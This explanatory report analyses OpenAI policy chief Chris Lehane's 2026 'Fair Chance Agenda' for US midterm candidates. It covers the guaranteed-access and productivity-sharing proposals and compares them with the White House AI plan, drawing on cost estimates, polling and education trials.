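# OpenAI's AI policy agenda for candidates in the 2026 US midterm elections

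## Who wrote the agenda, for whom, and what it says

The Fair Chance Agenda is a set of six proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) that Chris Lehane, chief global affairs officer of OpenAI, addressed to candidates in the 2026 US midterm elections. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Lehane runs its policy work. He published the proposals on January 19, 2026 in an essay, "A Fair Chance Agenda for 2026", which fills most of his *Special Edition* of The Prompt, OpenAI's policy newsletter. They range from a guaranteed minimum of AI service for every American to public ownership of about a third of the companies that build the most advanced systems.

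On November 3, 2026, Americans voted for all 435 members of the House and about a third of the Senate. Republicans held both chambers before the election. In a January poll by Emerson College Polling (*Majority (57%) think ICE's presence in communities is more harmful than beneficial*), 48% of likely voters said they would back the Democrat for Congress and 42% the Republican. The polling firm Cygnal (2026) found that voters preferred a divided Congress to full Republican control by 51% to 42%.

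AI companies had their own interest in the result because several states had begun to regulate AI and the companies wanted preemption, a federal law that displaces state laws on the same matter. OpenAI had asked the White House for it in March 2025, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted in July 2025 that a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation had since failed in Congress.

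Voters' opinions of programs like ChatGPT worsened between July and December 2025. When Napolitan News Service polled 1,000 registered voters on December 17 and 18, 41% called such programs good for America and 40% called them bad, compared with 48% and 28% in July. A much larger share, 77%, were concerned that AI would take jobs from Americans (Napolitan News Service, 2025).

Fox News interviewed 1,005 registered voters on January 23–26, in the week after the essay appeared. Six in ten thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and 63% lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate it properly, as Bevan reported in *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026). But half said AI had not made much difference in their own lives, and more said it had helped them (26%) than harmed them (20%), according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. By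 early March, 57% of voters in an NBC News poll thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The Washington Times (2026) reported that voters in that poll trusted neither party to deal with AI.

### Lehane's career

Lehane has spent three decades in political fights, mostly for Democrats and then for technology companies. He coined the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy" while working in the Clinton White House, according to Lapowsky's profile, *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. He was a spokesman for Al Gore's presidential campaign in 2000. In August 2015 Airbnb made him head of global policy and public affairs, Fortune (2015) reported. He helped the company fight off local housing rules.

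Lehane then set up Fairshake for the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. In 2024 it targeted candidates the industry considered hostile. An executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, where Lehane is on the board, credits him with having "helped us flip DC on its head".

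Lehane first became involved with OpenAI in November 2023, advising Sam Altman as a consultant when the board briefly removed Altman as chief executive. He joined the company in early 2024 and took over its global policy work that August. He also ran its communications on an interim basis for most of 2026, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (2026).

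Lapowsky, who interviewed 18 people for the profile, describes OpenAI as turning from courting regulators to fighting them during Lehane's rise. But OpenAI says it had publicly opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, before Lehane formally took the policy job. By the time candidates asked for his advice in the winter of 2025–26, Lehane had also helped design Leading the Future, a super PAC formed to oppose politicians who pushed state AI rules.

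### The argument of the essay

Lehane gave the essay a second heading, "How to Win as an AI Populist". Both incumbents and challengers, he writes, had been asking him what an AI agenda for 2026 should look like. His answer starts from three "realities" that such an agenda has to satisfy:

- The United States must stay ahead of China in AI.
- It must go on enjoying the technology's benefits, such as better health care and faster science.
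- Americans themselves have to come out ahead on jobs, on their children's safety and prospects, and on the cost of living.

The first two rule out slowing down, and nearly all the policy that follows serves the third. Lehane presents even the rivalry with China as an electoral constraint, saying that no politician can risk being the one who lost the AI race.

He then rejects two camps, without naming anyone in either. The people he calls "accelerationists" would leave AI to the market and promise cheap goods and optional work later. Those he calls "doomer elites" forecast mass job losses and want a small group of decision-makers to keep tight control of the technology. He writes that voters do not believe the first camp and do not want to believe the second.

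The agenda then provides a model stump speech for candidates. In it, the candidate says that wages have lagged, prices have risen, and AI is speeding everything up while a small group pulls ahead. The candidate argues that one loud side of the debate would push ahead regardless, and that towns that lived through the "China shock" (the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s) will not fall for that again. The other side would slow or stop AI and restrict it to experts and regulators, as Lehane thinks Europe does. The candidate instead proposes a "third path" of developing AI in the open and giving people enough access and education to make a living with it.

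Six proposals follow, here in the essay's order.

1. Every American should have guaranteed access to a baseline level of AI before 2030, together with teaching in how to use it and training throughout life.
2. The country should adopt a goal that Lehane calls a "participation economy", which ties AI use and the growth it brings to a middle-class income of about $147,000, and workers should share in the productivity gains they produce.
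3. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, should help pay for retraining and "shared prosperity", perhaps under a new corporate structure in which the public owns roughly a third.
4. AI companies should verify their users' ages, give parents time limits and other controls, and keep companion chatbots away from children.
5. The United States should invest heavily in power supply and data centers, and do it in a way that lowers electricity costs and creates union jobs.
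6. Laws should make it easier for families to use AI for their health now, in the expectation that AI will change what care costs.

Lehane names no bill, responsible agency or budget for any of these proposals, and his wording is stronger for some than for others. He says access should be "guaranteed" and age checks required, but introduces public ownership with the word "imagine". He also asserts, without citing a poll, that majorities want to beat China on AI and worry about jobs, children and prices. Surveys from that winter support at least his claim about jobs.

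### What the press summary changed

Many people will have learned of the agenda from Jones (2026), *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*, a short item that the news site Semafor published two days after the essay. Jones lists four proposals: free access to basic AI tools, a national tracker for productivity gains from technology, public-benefit corporate structures, and age verification for children. The summary is reasonable, but each item differs from what Lehane wrote in ways that matter for understanding what the policy would do.

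In the first proposal, Lehane promises "guaranteed access to a baseline level of AI" but does not use the word "free" or say who would pay. A government could meet such a guarantee with a subsidy, a voucher, terminals in public libraries or a free product.

Lehane makes two separate requests, neither of which is for a national tracker as such. One is the national goal, which he compares to the way the country tracks inflation and unemployment. The other is that "we should push AI companies" to share real-time data on productivity gains, so that policymakers know where to support workers and pay them more. A tracker is a fair guess at what the two would add up to, but the term hides the burden on AI companies of handing over their data.

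Jones understates the proposal on corporate structure. Public-benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, already exist. Lehane treats the form as a starting point and says that "we should go further", to the one-third public stake.

Age verification is meant to protect children, but it would affect adults too. The essay calls for "requiring that companies verify a user's age" and makes no exception for adults. Such an exception seems hard to make, because a company cannot identify minors without some check on everyone. The day after the essay came out, OpenAI announced a model that predicts from behavior whether a user is a minor. According to Jones, adults wrongly flagged by the model can submit a photo to lift the restrictions, so most people do not have to show a document. The essay leaves open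 whether such a prediction would count as the verification that Lehane wants the law to require.

Jones also says OpenAI urges candidates to shed their "accelerationist" or "doomer" labels, but the essay applies those labels to the two sides of the public debate and describes candidates as stuck between them.

### Whether it is OpenAI's agenda

The newsletter introduces the text as a personal essay, and Lehane writes that he has shared these ideas "in my personal capacity" with candidates who asked. The phrase may have a legal purpose, since US law bars corporations from contributing money or services to federal candidates but lets individuals volunteer advice.

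Other evidence connects the agenda to OpenAI, though. OpenAI sent it to subscribers of its policy newsletter, in an issue that also promotes an OpenAI training program for newsrooms. Lapowsky notes that Lehane published it while representing OpenAI in meetings with foreign leaders at the World Economic Forum. Lehane also answers the expected objection that public ownership is unrealistic by citing OpenAI, which has allocated about 30% of its business to the foundation that governs it.

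The proposals can fairly be called "OpenAI's agenda" because they came from OpenAI and were shaped by its experience and interests, but they are not commitments. OpenAI does not promise anywhere in the essay to publish productivity data, accept a public shareholder or support a particular bill, and a candidate who ran on the one-third stake could not have held the company to it. The evidence of what OpenAI was willing to do is in its products, lobbying and spending, which have to be checked separately for each proposal.

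### The Trump administration's plan

Jones called Lehane's proposals "notably different" from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025. The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and consists almost entirely of instructions to federal agencies.

Lehane's agenda and the White House's Action Plan are close on the race with China and on construction. Both contrast China's growing power supply with America's, and both favor geothermal and nuclear energy. OpenAI had borrowed the administration's slogan for the title of an issue of The Prompt, "Why We Need to Build, Baby, Build" (listed in OpenAI, 2025). Jones says Lehane stresses clean energy more than the White House does, but the gap is narrow. CSET criticized the Action Plan for leaving out solar and wind, and Lehane does not mention them either.

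The main difference between the agenda and the White House's Action Plan is who gets the gains from AI. The Action Plan does not guarantee the public access to AI, give the public a stake in AI companies or require age checks. On workers, the White House tells federal statisticians to study AI's effects with data they already collect, and it directs money toward retraining. Lehane wants new data from the companies and a share of the proceeds for employees. Lawyers pointed out to Bloomberg Law that the plan does not mention pay (*Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus*, 2025).

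Some of this difference is due to the type of document, since an administration writing orders for its own agencies cannot legislate, while candidates for Congress are running for the power to do so. The premises also differ. The Action Plan expects AI to complement Americans' work, not replace it, which would leave little to redistribute. In Lehane's stump speech, working people lose ground unless the government acts.

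Under the White House plan, agencies are to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award AI-related funds, though the plan leaves room for "prudent" state laws. Lehane never uses the word "preemption", but he calls for "a single national overall AI safety standard" in the paragraph on protecting children. If Congress wrote such a standard to override state rules, OpenAI would get what it asked the White House for in March 2025.

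### Who holds the two extremes

Lehane's third path is distinctive only if people hold the positions on either side of it, and the wording points to two people.

In the accelerationist passage, work becomes optional, "like playing sports or a video game". Elon Musk had used the same comparison two months earlier at an investment forum in Washington. Rogelberg's *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* (2025) quotes him as saying, "It'll be like playing sports or a video game or something like that." Musk shares the accelerationist expectation of abundance, but the view that the market will sort things out fits him less well, because he has also suggested a "universal high income" to sustain people without jobs. He has not explained how it would work. Rogelberg notes that the proposal is close to the thinking of Altman, Lehane's chief executive, who has advocated a universal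 basic income.

The doomer passage, in which 20% of jobs are wiped out and the national debt shrinks, resembles what Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, said in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Amodei described a possible future in which "the budget is balanced — and 20% of people don't have jobs". He separately forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period has not ended, but in July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026).

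The passage describes Amodei's views poorly. He told Axios that he was "not a doomsayer" and said of the technology, "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it." He suggested steering it. His ideas included more public data on how workers use AI, better-briefed lawmakers, and a levy of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn from their models, which the government would redistribute. Two of these ideas closely resemble Lehane's second and third proposals. Amodei did not call for control by a small elite in the interview.

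Some people do want to slow AI down, including Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who are behind a bill called the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. But they are left-wing populists, so the word "elites" fits them poorly. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has advocated control by experts and regulators. In May 2023 he asked Congress for an agency to license AI developers, a position he has since walked back. Lehane's doomer combines Amodei's forecast, the moratorium supporters' remedy and a preference for gatekeeping. Altman once came closer to that preference than Amodei did in that interview.

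The accelerationist label can also be applied to Lehane, who told Axios in March 2025 that "maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity". That falls some way short of trusting everything to the market, but it differs from the language of the January essay, and the public mood had changed in between. It also seems relevant that the two men whose words he echoes both compete with OpenAI, and that Musk was suing it.

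Both outlooks have a following among voters, and the cautious one is larger. *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lehane cited his own polling in a later memo, which reuses the idea of a third path. In that polling, 24% favored a pause in AI development and 66% supported continuing it. The 66% consists of 53% who wanted stronger safeguards and about 13% who would continue without them. Lehane has an interest in the results, and a differently worded question might have changed them, but they suggest that most voters were already between his two camps and wanted more regulation than they had.

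## Guaranteed access to basic AI tools

Lehane calls his first proposal "Make AI a basic right". He wants access guaranteed before 2030, AI literacy made as fundamental as reading, writing and math, and certification made widely available throughout life. He writes that China is aiming for nationwide AI education by 2030 and that the United States needs to get there first.

China is a competitor on AI literacy, but its target covers only part of what Lehane proposes. In late 2024 China's Ministry of Education told local authorities to make AI education basically universal in primary and secondary schools by 2030. The target does not guarantee anyone access to AI tools, and the ministry's 2025 guidelines even forbid primary-school pupils from using open-ended generative AI on their own.

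Candidates elected to Congress could also do less about AI literacy than Lehane's wording suggests, because states and school districts decide what American schools teach and federal education law bars the federal government from mandating a curriculum. Congress can pay for teacher training, materials and research. OpenAI has its own certification program, and said in September 2025 that it would certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030.

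### What a guarantee would have to settle

Lehane does not define the baseline in the January essay, but he came closer five months earlier in *To get AI right, it should be a right* (Lehane, 2025). There he compared AI to electricity and clean water, and wrote that nobody should be locked out of modern life for lack of money. He wrote that "useful, free AI tools should be widely available", but ruled out "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". He noted that most of OpenAI's users were already on free versions.

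If that is the baseline, much of the country already has it, and it is hard to say what "guaranteed" adds. A company can lower the limits on a free product, fill it with advertising or withdraw it, and users have no claim against anyone. A subsidy helps people pay for a product, but companies still decide what the money buys. If a government runs the service or hires a contractor to run it, officials control its quality and are responsible for its failures. Only a legal entitlement would let someone who had been refused access demand it, and the law would have to define the service precisely enough for a court to tell whether a person had received it.

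One US precedent is Lifeline, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created in 1985 to help poor households pay for a telephone and expanded to broadband in 2016. Lifeline takes up to $9.25 off a household's monthly bill. A household qualifies if its income is at or below 135% of the federal poverty guidelines, or if a member is enrolled in a program such as Medicaid. Telephone companies fund Lifeline through a charge they generally pass on to customers, so it does not depend on an annual vote in Congress.

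Lifeline also shows how hard it is to keep a baseline up to date. In 2016 the FCC adopted a formula that was supposed to raise the minimum mobile data allowance as Americans' average use rose. When the formula would have required large increases, the FCC waived them, because carriers and advocates for the poor warned that companies would start charging for plans that had been free. It then held the allowance at 4.5 gigabytes a month for years. An AI guarantee would face the same pressure more often, since models improve faster than phone plans.

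The Affordable Connectivity Program, a more generous broadband program, gave most participating households up to $30 a month and had about 23 million households enrolled at its peak. It ended in June 2024, when the money ran out and Congress did not provide more. Lehane does not say which of these two funding methods he prefers, but the choice would strongly affect whether the guarantee survived a change of majority in Congress.

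Other countries have mostly started with students or relied on companies. Estonia's AI Leap program, a partnership between the state and private donors, began in the 2025–26 school year. Its founders planned to give about 20,000 tenth and eleventh graders access to AI tools, starting with a version of ChatGPT for education, and to train their teachers. In India, OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest subscription, to people who signed up from November 2025. The Indian offer reached far more people, but OpenAI set its terms and could end it.

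In his 2025 article, Lehane also wrote that access should be to AI "that keeps getting better", and that people should be able to switch services and take their data and preferences with them. He left both conditions out of the January essay. The first rules out a fixed baseline like Lifeline's. The second would stop a guarantee from tying people to one supplier. It would also help OpenAI compete with Google and Microsoft, which can build their own assistants into products that people already use.

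### What it would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults. Assuming, for illustration, that a basic chatbot costs $2 per person per month to run, providing it to every adult would cost about $6.5 billion a year (270 million × $2 × 12).

This figure depends heavily on the assumed price and number of users. Buying everyone a $20 monthly subscription would cost the government about $65 billion a year. Paying $2 a month only for people who used the service would cost about $3.2 billion a year if half of adults used it.

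The third factor is time, because AI is getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five AI tests had been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science; less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Costs fall fastest just after a level of performance is first reached. Two years later, the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year, which may be the better estimate for a basic service, since it would probably run on older capabilities.

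| What the guarantee promises | First year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same performance, with costs falling 13-fold a year | $6.5 billion | $500 million | $38 million |
| The same performance, with costs falling 4.7-fold a year | $6.5 billion | $1.4 billion | $290 million |
| The best performance that $2 a month will buy | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion |

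The first two rows should not be extrapolated far into the future. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the service would cost about $230,000 a year for the whole country after four years. That figure is far too low, because customer support, security and fraud prevention do not get cheaper at that rate. Roodman and Bye also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. One of their readers, Nils Lehr, objected that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may come from a temporary subsidy.

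Even so, the estimate means that the debate about cost should focus on how far the guaranteed baseline may fall behind the best models. Guaranteeing the AI of a particular year soon becomes cheap, but few people will want it by then. Keeping the baseline closer to the best models is more expensive. A legislator could set a fixed performance level, a maximum lag or a budget, but only a budget makes the cost predictable.

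### Who already has access

ChatGPT has had a free version since its launch in 2022. At the time of the January essay, free users could send about ten messages to the main model every five hours before the service switched them to a smaller one. On January 16, three days before the essay came out, OpenAI announced it would test ads in the free version and in ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. The test began in February. OpenAI places the ads below ChatGPT's answers and says the ads do not influence the answers. Free users who turn the ads off get fewer messages.

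Advertising makes a free tier easier to sustain, which helps meet a guarantee of access without public money. But people on the guaranteed tier would see ads, while those who could afford a better plan would not. Lehane does not mention advertising in the essay.

Very few Americans pay for AI. PNC Bank found from its card data that about 2% of US households had a subscription, according to *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026). Bank of America put the share among its own customers at about 3%. Most subscribers in PNC's data paid $20 a month, and the average subscription lasted seven months.

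Many more people use the free products. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and 49% said they had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). In polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*).

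AI use rises steeply with income and education. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) reports data that the Census Bureau collected in June 2025 and released in April 2026. In 40% of households with incomes under $25,000, someone had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 77% of households with incomes of $150,000 or more. Household use was 30% among respondents who had not finished high school and 75% among those with a bachelor's degree. Use also varied with age, though less evenly. Among people aged 40 to 54, 65% reported AI use in their household, slightly more than among those aged 25 to 39. The figure for people over 55 was 45%. The Pew survey, which asked about individuals, also found that most people aged 50 and older do not use chatbots.

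In the policy agenda it published in June, OpenAI (2026) said that more of its users earned under $100,000 than over it. Most workers earn less than $100,000, so this can be true despite the gap in the Census data. It is little evidence of how likely a poor person is to use ChatGPT.

A guarantee would close only part of the gap. It would help people who reach the limits of free products, and people who lack a device or an internet connection if it paid for those. But in a Pew Research Center survey, 83% of people who never use chatbots gave lack of interest as a reason, and 60% called it a major reason. Concern about what would happen to their personal information was a reason for 79%. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026) also reports that most non-users have no plans to start soon. Non-users are about half of all adults, so roughly four in ten American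 adults neither use a chatbot nor, by their own account, have much interest in one. Free access by itself will not do much for them. Teaching might help, and so might stronger privacy rules, though Lehane does not include such rules in this proposal.

### Whether access helps people learn

The case for a guarantee also rests on the assumption that people benefit once they have the tools. Schools and universities are the best place to test this, because researchers can randomly give AI to some classes and not others. Four large trials published in 2026 had very different results. Researchers usually measure such effects in standard deviations (SDs), which describe how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of about a quarter of an SD moves a middle-ranked student to about the 60th percentile.

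The most favorable result comes from Sierra Leone, where the LearnLM Team at Google and its partner Fab AI enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). For eight weeks, half of the classrooms used Gemini, in a mode that asks guiding questions, for half of their lessons. Students worked in pairs on one device, and a teacher introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterward. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which the team equates to more than a year of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was also testing its own product, though it hired an outside firm to write and administer the tests.

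Those gains were larger for students who started with stronger mathematical skills, which is a problem for a policy meant to help people who are behind. The effect grew by about 0.2 SD for each SD of initial skill. On that pattern, a student one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. The researchers say new educational technology often widens gaps in this way.

A trial in Tennessee is a closer parallel to an American guarantee. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 middle schools for two school years. Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned whole grades to use Khan Academy, a math practice website, together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial sessions. The other grades had their usual lessons, which often included other math software. The program cost about $15 per student per year and raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations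 over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation would raise it by 0.14 standard deviations. Sal Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, emphasizes this estimate in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Khan Academy did not design or conduct the trial.

The AI probably did not produce even these gains, which are about what Khan Academy achieves without a tutor. Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but on two out of every three practice days the typical student did not write to it at all. Students who made mistakes rarely asked for help, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The tutor was free and on the screen during mandatory sessions. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that engagement is the limiting factor in AI tutoring, and a guarantee of access would not increase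 engagement.

A trial at the University of Maryland is the most discouraging of the four and the hardest to interpret. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the fall of 2025. They randomly chose half of the instructors to add an AI assistant that drew on their course materials. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower where students had the assistant, and participation in online course activities was 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but the statistical evidence was weaker. The estimated losses among first-generation students, whose parents had not completed college, were more than twice those of other students.

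Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant caused this. Only about 15% of the students who were offered it ever used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If only users were affected, and the same share of students used it in the matched sections, each user would have had to drop by about 2.5 SD, which is not believable. Having the assistant may have changed how instructors taught, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance, which is a real risk with only 30 instructors. Few instructors turned on the tutoring mode, so most students who used the assistant got direct answers. The trial is only weak evidence that access does harm, though it gives no support to the idea that access helps.

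*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university commissioned the study before deciding whether to offer the assistant to all 40,000 of its students. That order seems sensible, and a national guarantee with a fixed deadline would make it harder to follow.

A larger university trial, however, found that AI improved learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters and let instructors design the AI tools they thought would help their own classes. Students' engagement and satisfaction did not change. In Sierra Leone, too, teachers planned the lessons and decided what students would do with the AI. Most of the Tennessee students ignored the tutor, which they were free to do even with a teacher in the room.

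If that explains the difference, then money for teachers' time and training would help students more than money for subscriptions, and Lehane's literacy proposal matters more than his access proposal. A guarantee would most likely provide an ordinary chatbot, which may be the wrong tool for learning. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment in which high school students with unrestricted use of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it. Students who used a version that guided them did not do worse on the exams.

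The participants in these trials were students taking courses, but Lehane's guarantee would cover everyone. An adult who uses a chatbot to write a letter to a landlord may not care about learning to write one unaided. The evidence on time saved at work is more favorable to AI, but it is relevant to Lehane's second proposal, not this one.

### Whose product the public would be buying

OpenAI's head of policy is proposing that the government guarantee everyone a chatbot, which is an obvious conflict of interest because OpenAI makes one of the most popular chatbots in the world. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, an essay on a later version of OpenAI's ideas, grants that suspicion of self-interest is warranted. It still recommends taking the ideas seriously, because public institutions have produced nothing as comprehensive.

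How much the conflict matters depends on the form of the guarantee. If companies met it with free products, taxpayers would pay nothing, though the companies would gain users and advertising revenue. A subsidy is harder to defend because companies already give basic AI away, so much of the money would pay them for users they would have served anyway. A school district that bought subscriptions for every student would also be training future customers for AI companies, as schools did for computer makers that sold them cheap machines.

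Some critics want public AI instead. A writer for Tech Policy Press points out that SB 1047, a California safety bill, would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 after OpenAI lobbied him to. The writer thinks CalCompute reflects the same aim as OpenAI's talk of a right to AI. This history is awkward for OpenAI, but CalCompute would have given computing power to people who build AI, while Lehane's baseline is for people who use it. OpenAI may also have opposed the bill mainly for its safety rules, or because it thought states should not be writing them. California revived CalCompute in SB 53, a 2025 law that set up a consortium to plan it, and in June OpenAI named SB 53 among the state safety laws it supports.

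A public chatbot would be a bigger step. Switzerland has shown that a government can at least produce the model. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open language model, in September 2025. A public library system or a state could run a model like that without advertising, let people inspect its rules, and keep the service going when a company might shut it down.

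Publicly built models have been much weaker than the leading commercial ones, so a public chatbot might give poor people a worse product than the free one they already have. The government would also hold records of what citizens asked, which may not reassure people who avoid chatbots because of privacy concerns. Officials would also come under pressure over the chatbot's answers on politics.

A voucher that people could spend with any qualified provider, public or private, would avoid some of these problems, and it fits what Lehane wrote in 2025 about choice and switching. It would still increase demand for the industry as a whole. The case for a voucher would be stronger if it went only to people who cannot get useful service for free, just as Lifeline is limited to poor households, but then it would not be the universal right that Lehane proposes.

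### From a right to "affordable access"

OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper on how governments should prepare for AI that surpasses people. Among other measures, the paper proposes a "Right to AI". According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI called for free or low-cost options and compared the spread of AI to past literacy campaigns and to the extension of electricity and the internet to remote places. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, a newsletter essay, notes that OpenAI singled out workers, small businesses, schools, libraries and underserved communities. The essay interprets this as treating AI as a universal service, which is how US law treats the telephone.

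OpenAI used weaker wording in its June policy agenda. It wrote that it supports "policies that expand affordable access to useful AI", and cited the free version of ChatGPT as evidence of its own commitment. It no longer mentioned a right, a guarantee or 2030. It was more specific about teaching, and asked for teacher training with protected time, for devices and broadband in schools and libraries, and for research on how AI affects learning.

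OpenAI named three state measures it supports on frontier model safety, but none on access. In 2025, House members introduced the LIFT AI Act, which would have the National Science Foundation fund AI literacy materials and teacher training for schools but would not give anyone access to a chatbot.

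## Tracking productivity gains from AI and sharing them with workers

Lehane's second proposal, the "participation economy", combines the $147,000 income goal with calls for AI companies to provide real-time productivity data and for workers to share in the value they produce with AI. He also asks for looser occupational licensing, which would raise pay by opening better-paid work to more people.

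For this to work, AI has to raise output, someone has to measure the gain, and employers have to pass some of it on. By late 2026 there was good evidence that workers believe AI saves them time, weaker evidence that companies produce more as a result, and very little evidence that pay rises.

### Where the $147,000 comes from

The essay describes $147,000 as "about the income needed for a secure middle-class life" and gives no source. Lehane adds that it should be "a real target and not a Reddit argument", which seems to refer to a dispute that spread online in late November 2025, after portfolio manager Michael Green argued on Substack that the US poverty line for a family of four, then about $32,000, should be about $140,000. Green also wrote about the rising price of "participation" in modern life, and Lehane uses the same word for his whole goal.

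Green reached his number in two ways. First, he updated the formula behind the official poverty line. In 1963, Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, multiplied the cost of a minimal food budget by three because families spent about a third of their income on food. The government has since adjusted the line for inflation. Green argued that groceries now take only 5–7% of a family's spending, so the multiplier should be about 16, which gave him a line between $130,000 and $150,000. Second, he added up the bills of a two-earner family with two young children, including about $33,000 for child care and $23,000 for housing, and got about $136,500 before taxes.

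Economists, including Tyler Cowen and Noah Smith, criticized Green's calculation of a $140,000 poverty line. People spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, so his multiplier makes a country look poorer as it becomes more prosperous. His household budget used prices from Essex County, New Jersey, an expensive place to live, and assumed full-time paid care for two small children at once. Most families never buy that much care, and the rest buy it for only a few years. His line would classify most American families as poor, including many that own a house and two cars.

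Lehane avoids most of this by calling his figure the price of middle-class security rather than a poverty line. But he does not say whether it applies to a person or a household, what household size and location it assumes, or what share of the country should reach it. Median household income was $83,730 in 2024, so reaching his figure of $147,000 would take an increase of about 76%. Output per hour has grown an average of 2.1% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If median income grew at that rate after inflation, it would reach $147,000 in about 27 years.

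The comparison with inflation and unemployment is also weaker than it sounds. Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, and the Federal Reserve can change interest rates to do so. The Census Bureau already publishes median household income every year, but no agency has both a mandate to raise it and the tools to do so, and Lehane doesn't propose creating either.

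### How economists measure productivity

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it by dividing an index of output, adjusted for price changes, by an index of the hours worked by everyone, including the self-employed. If a firm produces 1,000 units in 100 hours, its productivity is 10 units an hour. If AI lets it produce the same amount in 98 hours, its productivity rises by about 2%.

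The headline productivity figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP, and leaves out government, nonprofits and households. If AI halves the time that public school teachers spend on lesson plans, the figure does not change, although better-paid teachers are among the benefits Lehane promises. The figure also reflects every other influence on output, such as new machinery, energy use, management and workers' skills, so a rise does not show that AI was the cause.

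An AI company's own records, by contrast, show a great deal about how people use AI but very little about its effects on output, wages or hiring. If a lawyer uses a chatbot to draft a contract in 20 minutes instead of two hours, the company can see the request, the draft, the time and perhaps the name of the law firm. It can't see whether the lawyer rewrote the draft, whether the client got a smaller bill, or whether the firm took on another case or decided not to hire a junior associate.

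AI companies can try to estimate productivity gains from their users' conversations. In November 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude estimate, from 100,000 conversations, how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates implied that Claude cut the time for a task by about 80%, and Anthropic calculated that universal use of such models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth over a decade. But the task times were Claude's guesses, and the method did not count the time people spent checking and correcting the work after the conversation ended.

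Usage is a poor proxy for productivity gains. OpenAI's September 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations found that roughly 70% of messages on its consumer plans were unrelated to work, so total use could double without changing economic output.

The logs would still be useful. Official statistics arrive months late and rely on samples, while an AI company can see within days that, say, insurance adjusters have started using its models for a new kind of task. A labor department could use that information to decide where to look, then use other data to find out what happened to the adjusters.

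### From hours saved to output

How much AI time savings raise output depends on how the saved time is used. For example, if 40% of workers use AI and each saves 5% of their hours, the workforce saves 2% of its total hours. Output rises by about 2% if workers spend all of that time on equally productive work, and by about 1% if they spend half of it that way. If employers instead cut paid hours by the amount saved, output stays the same but measured productivity rises. If workers finish early but stay on the clock, neither changes.

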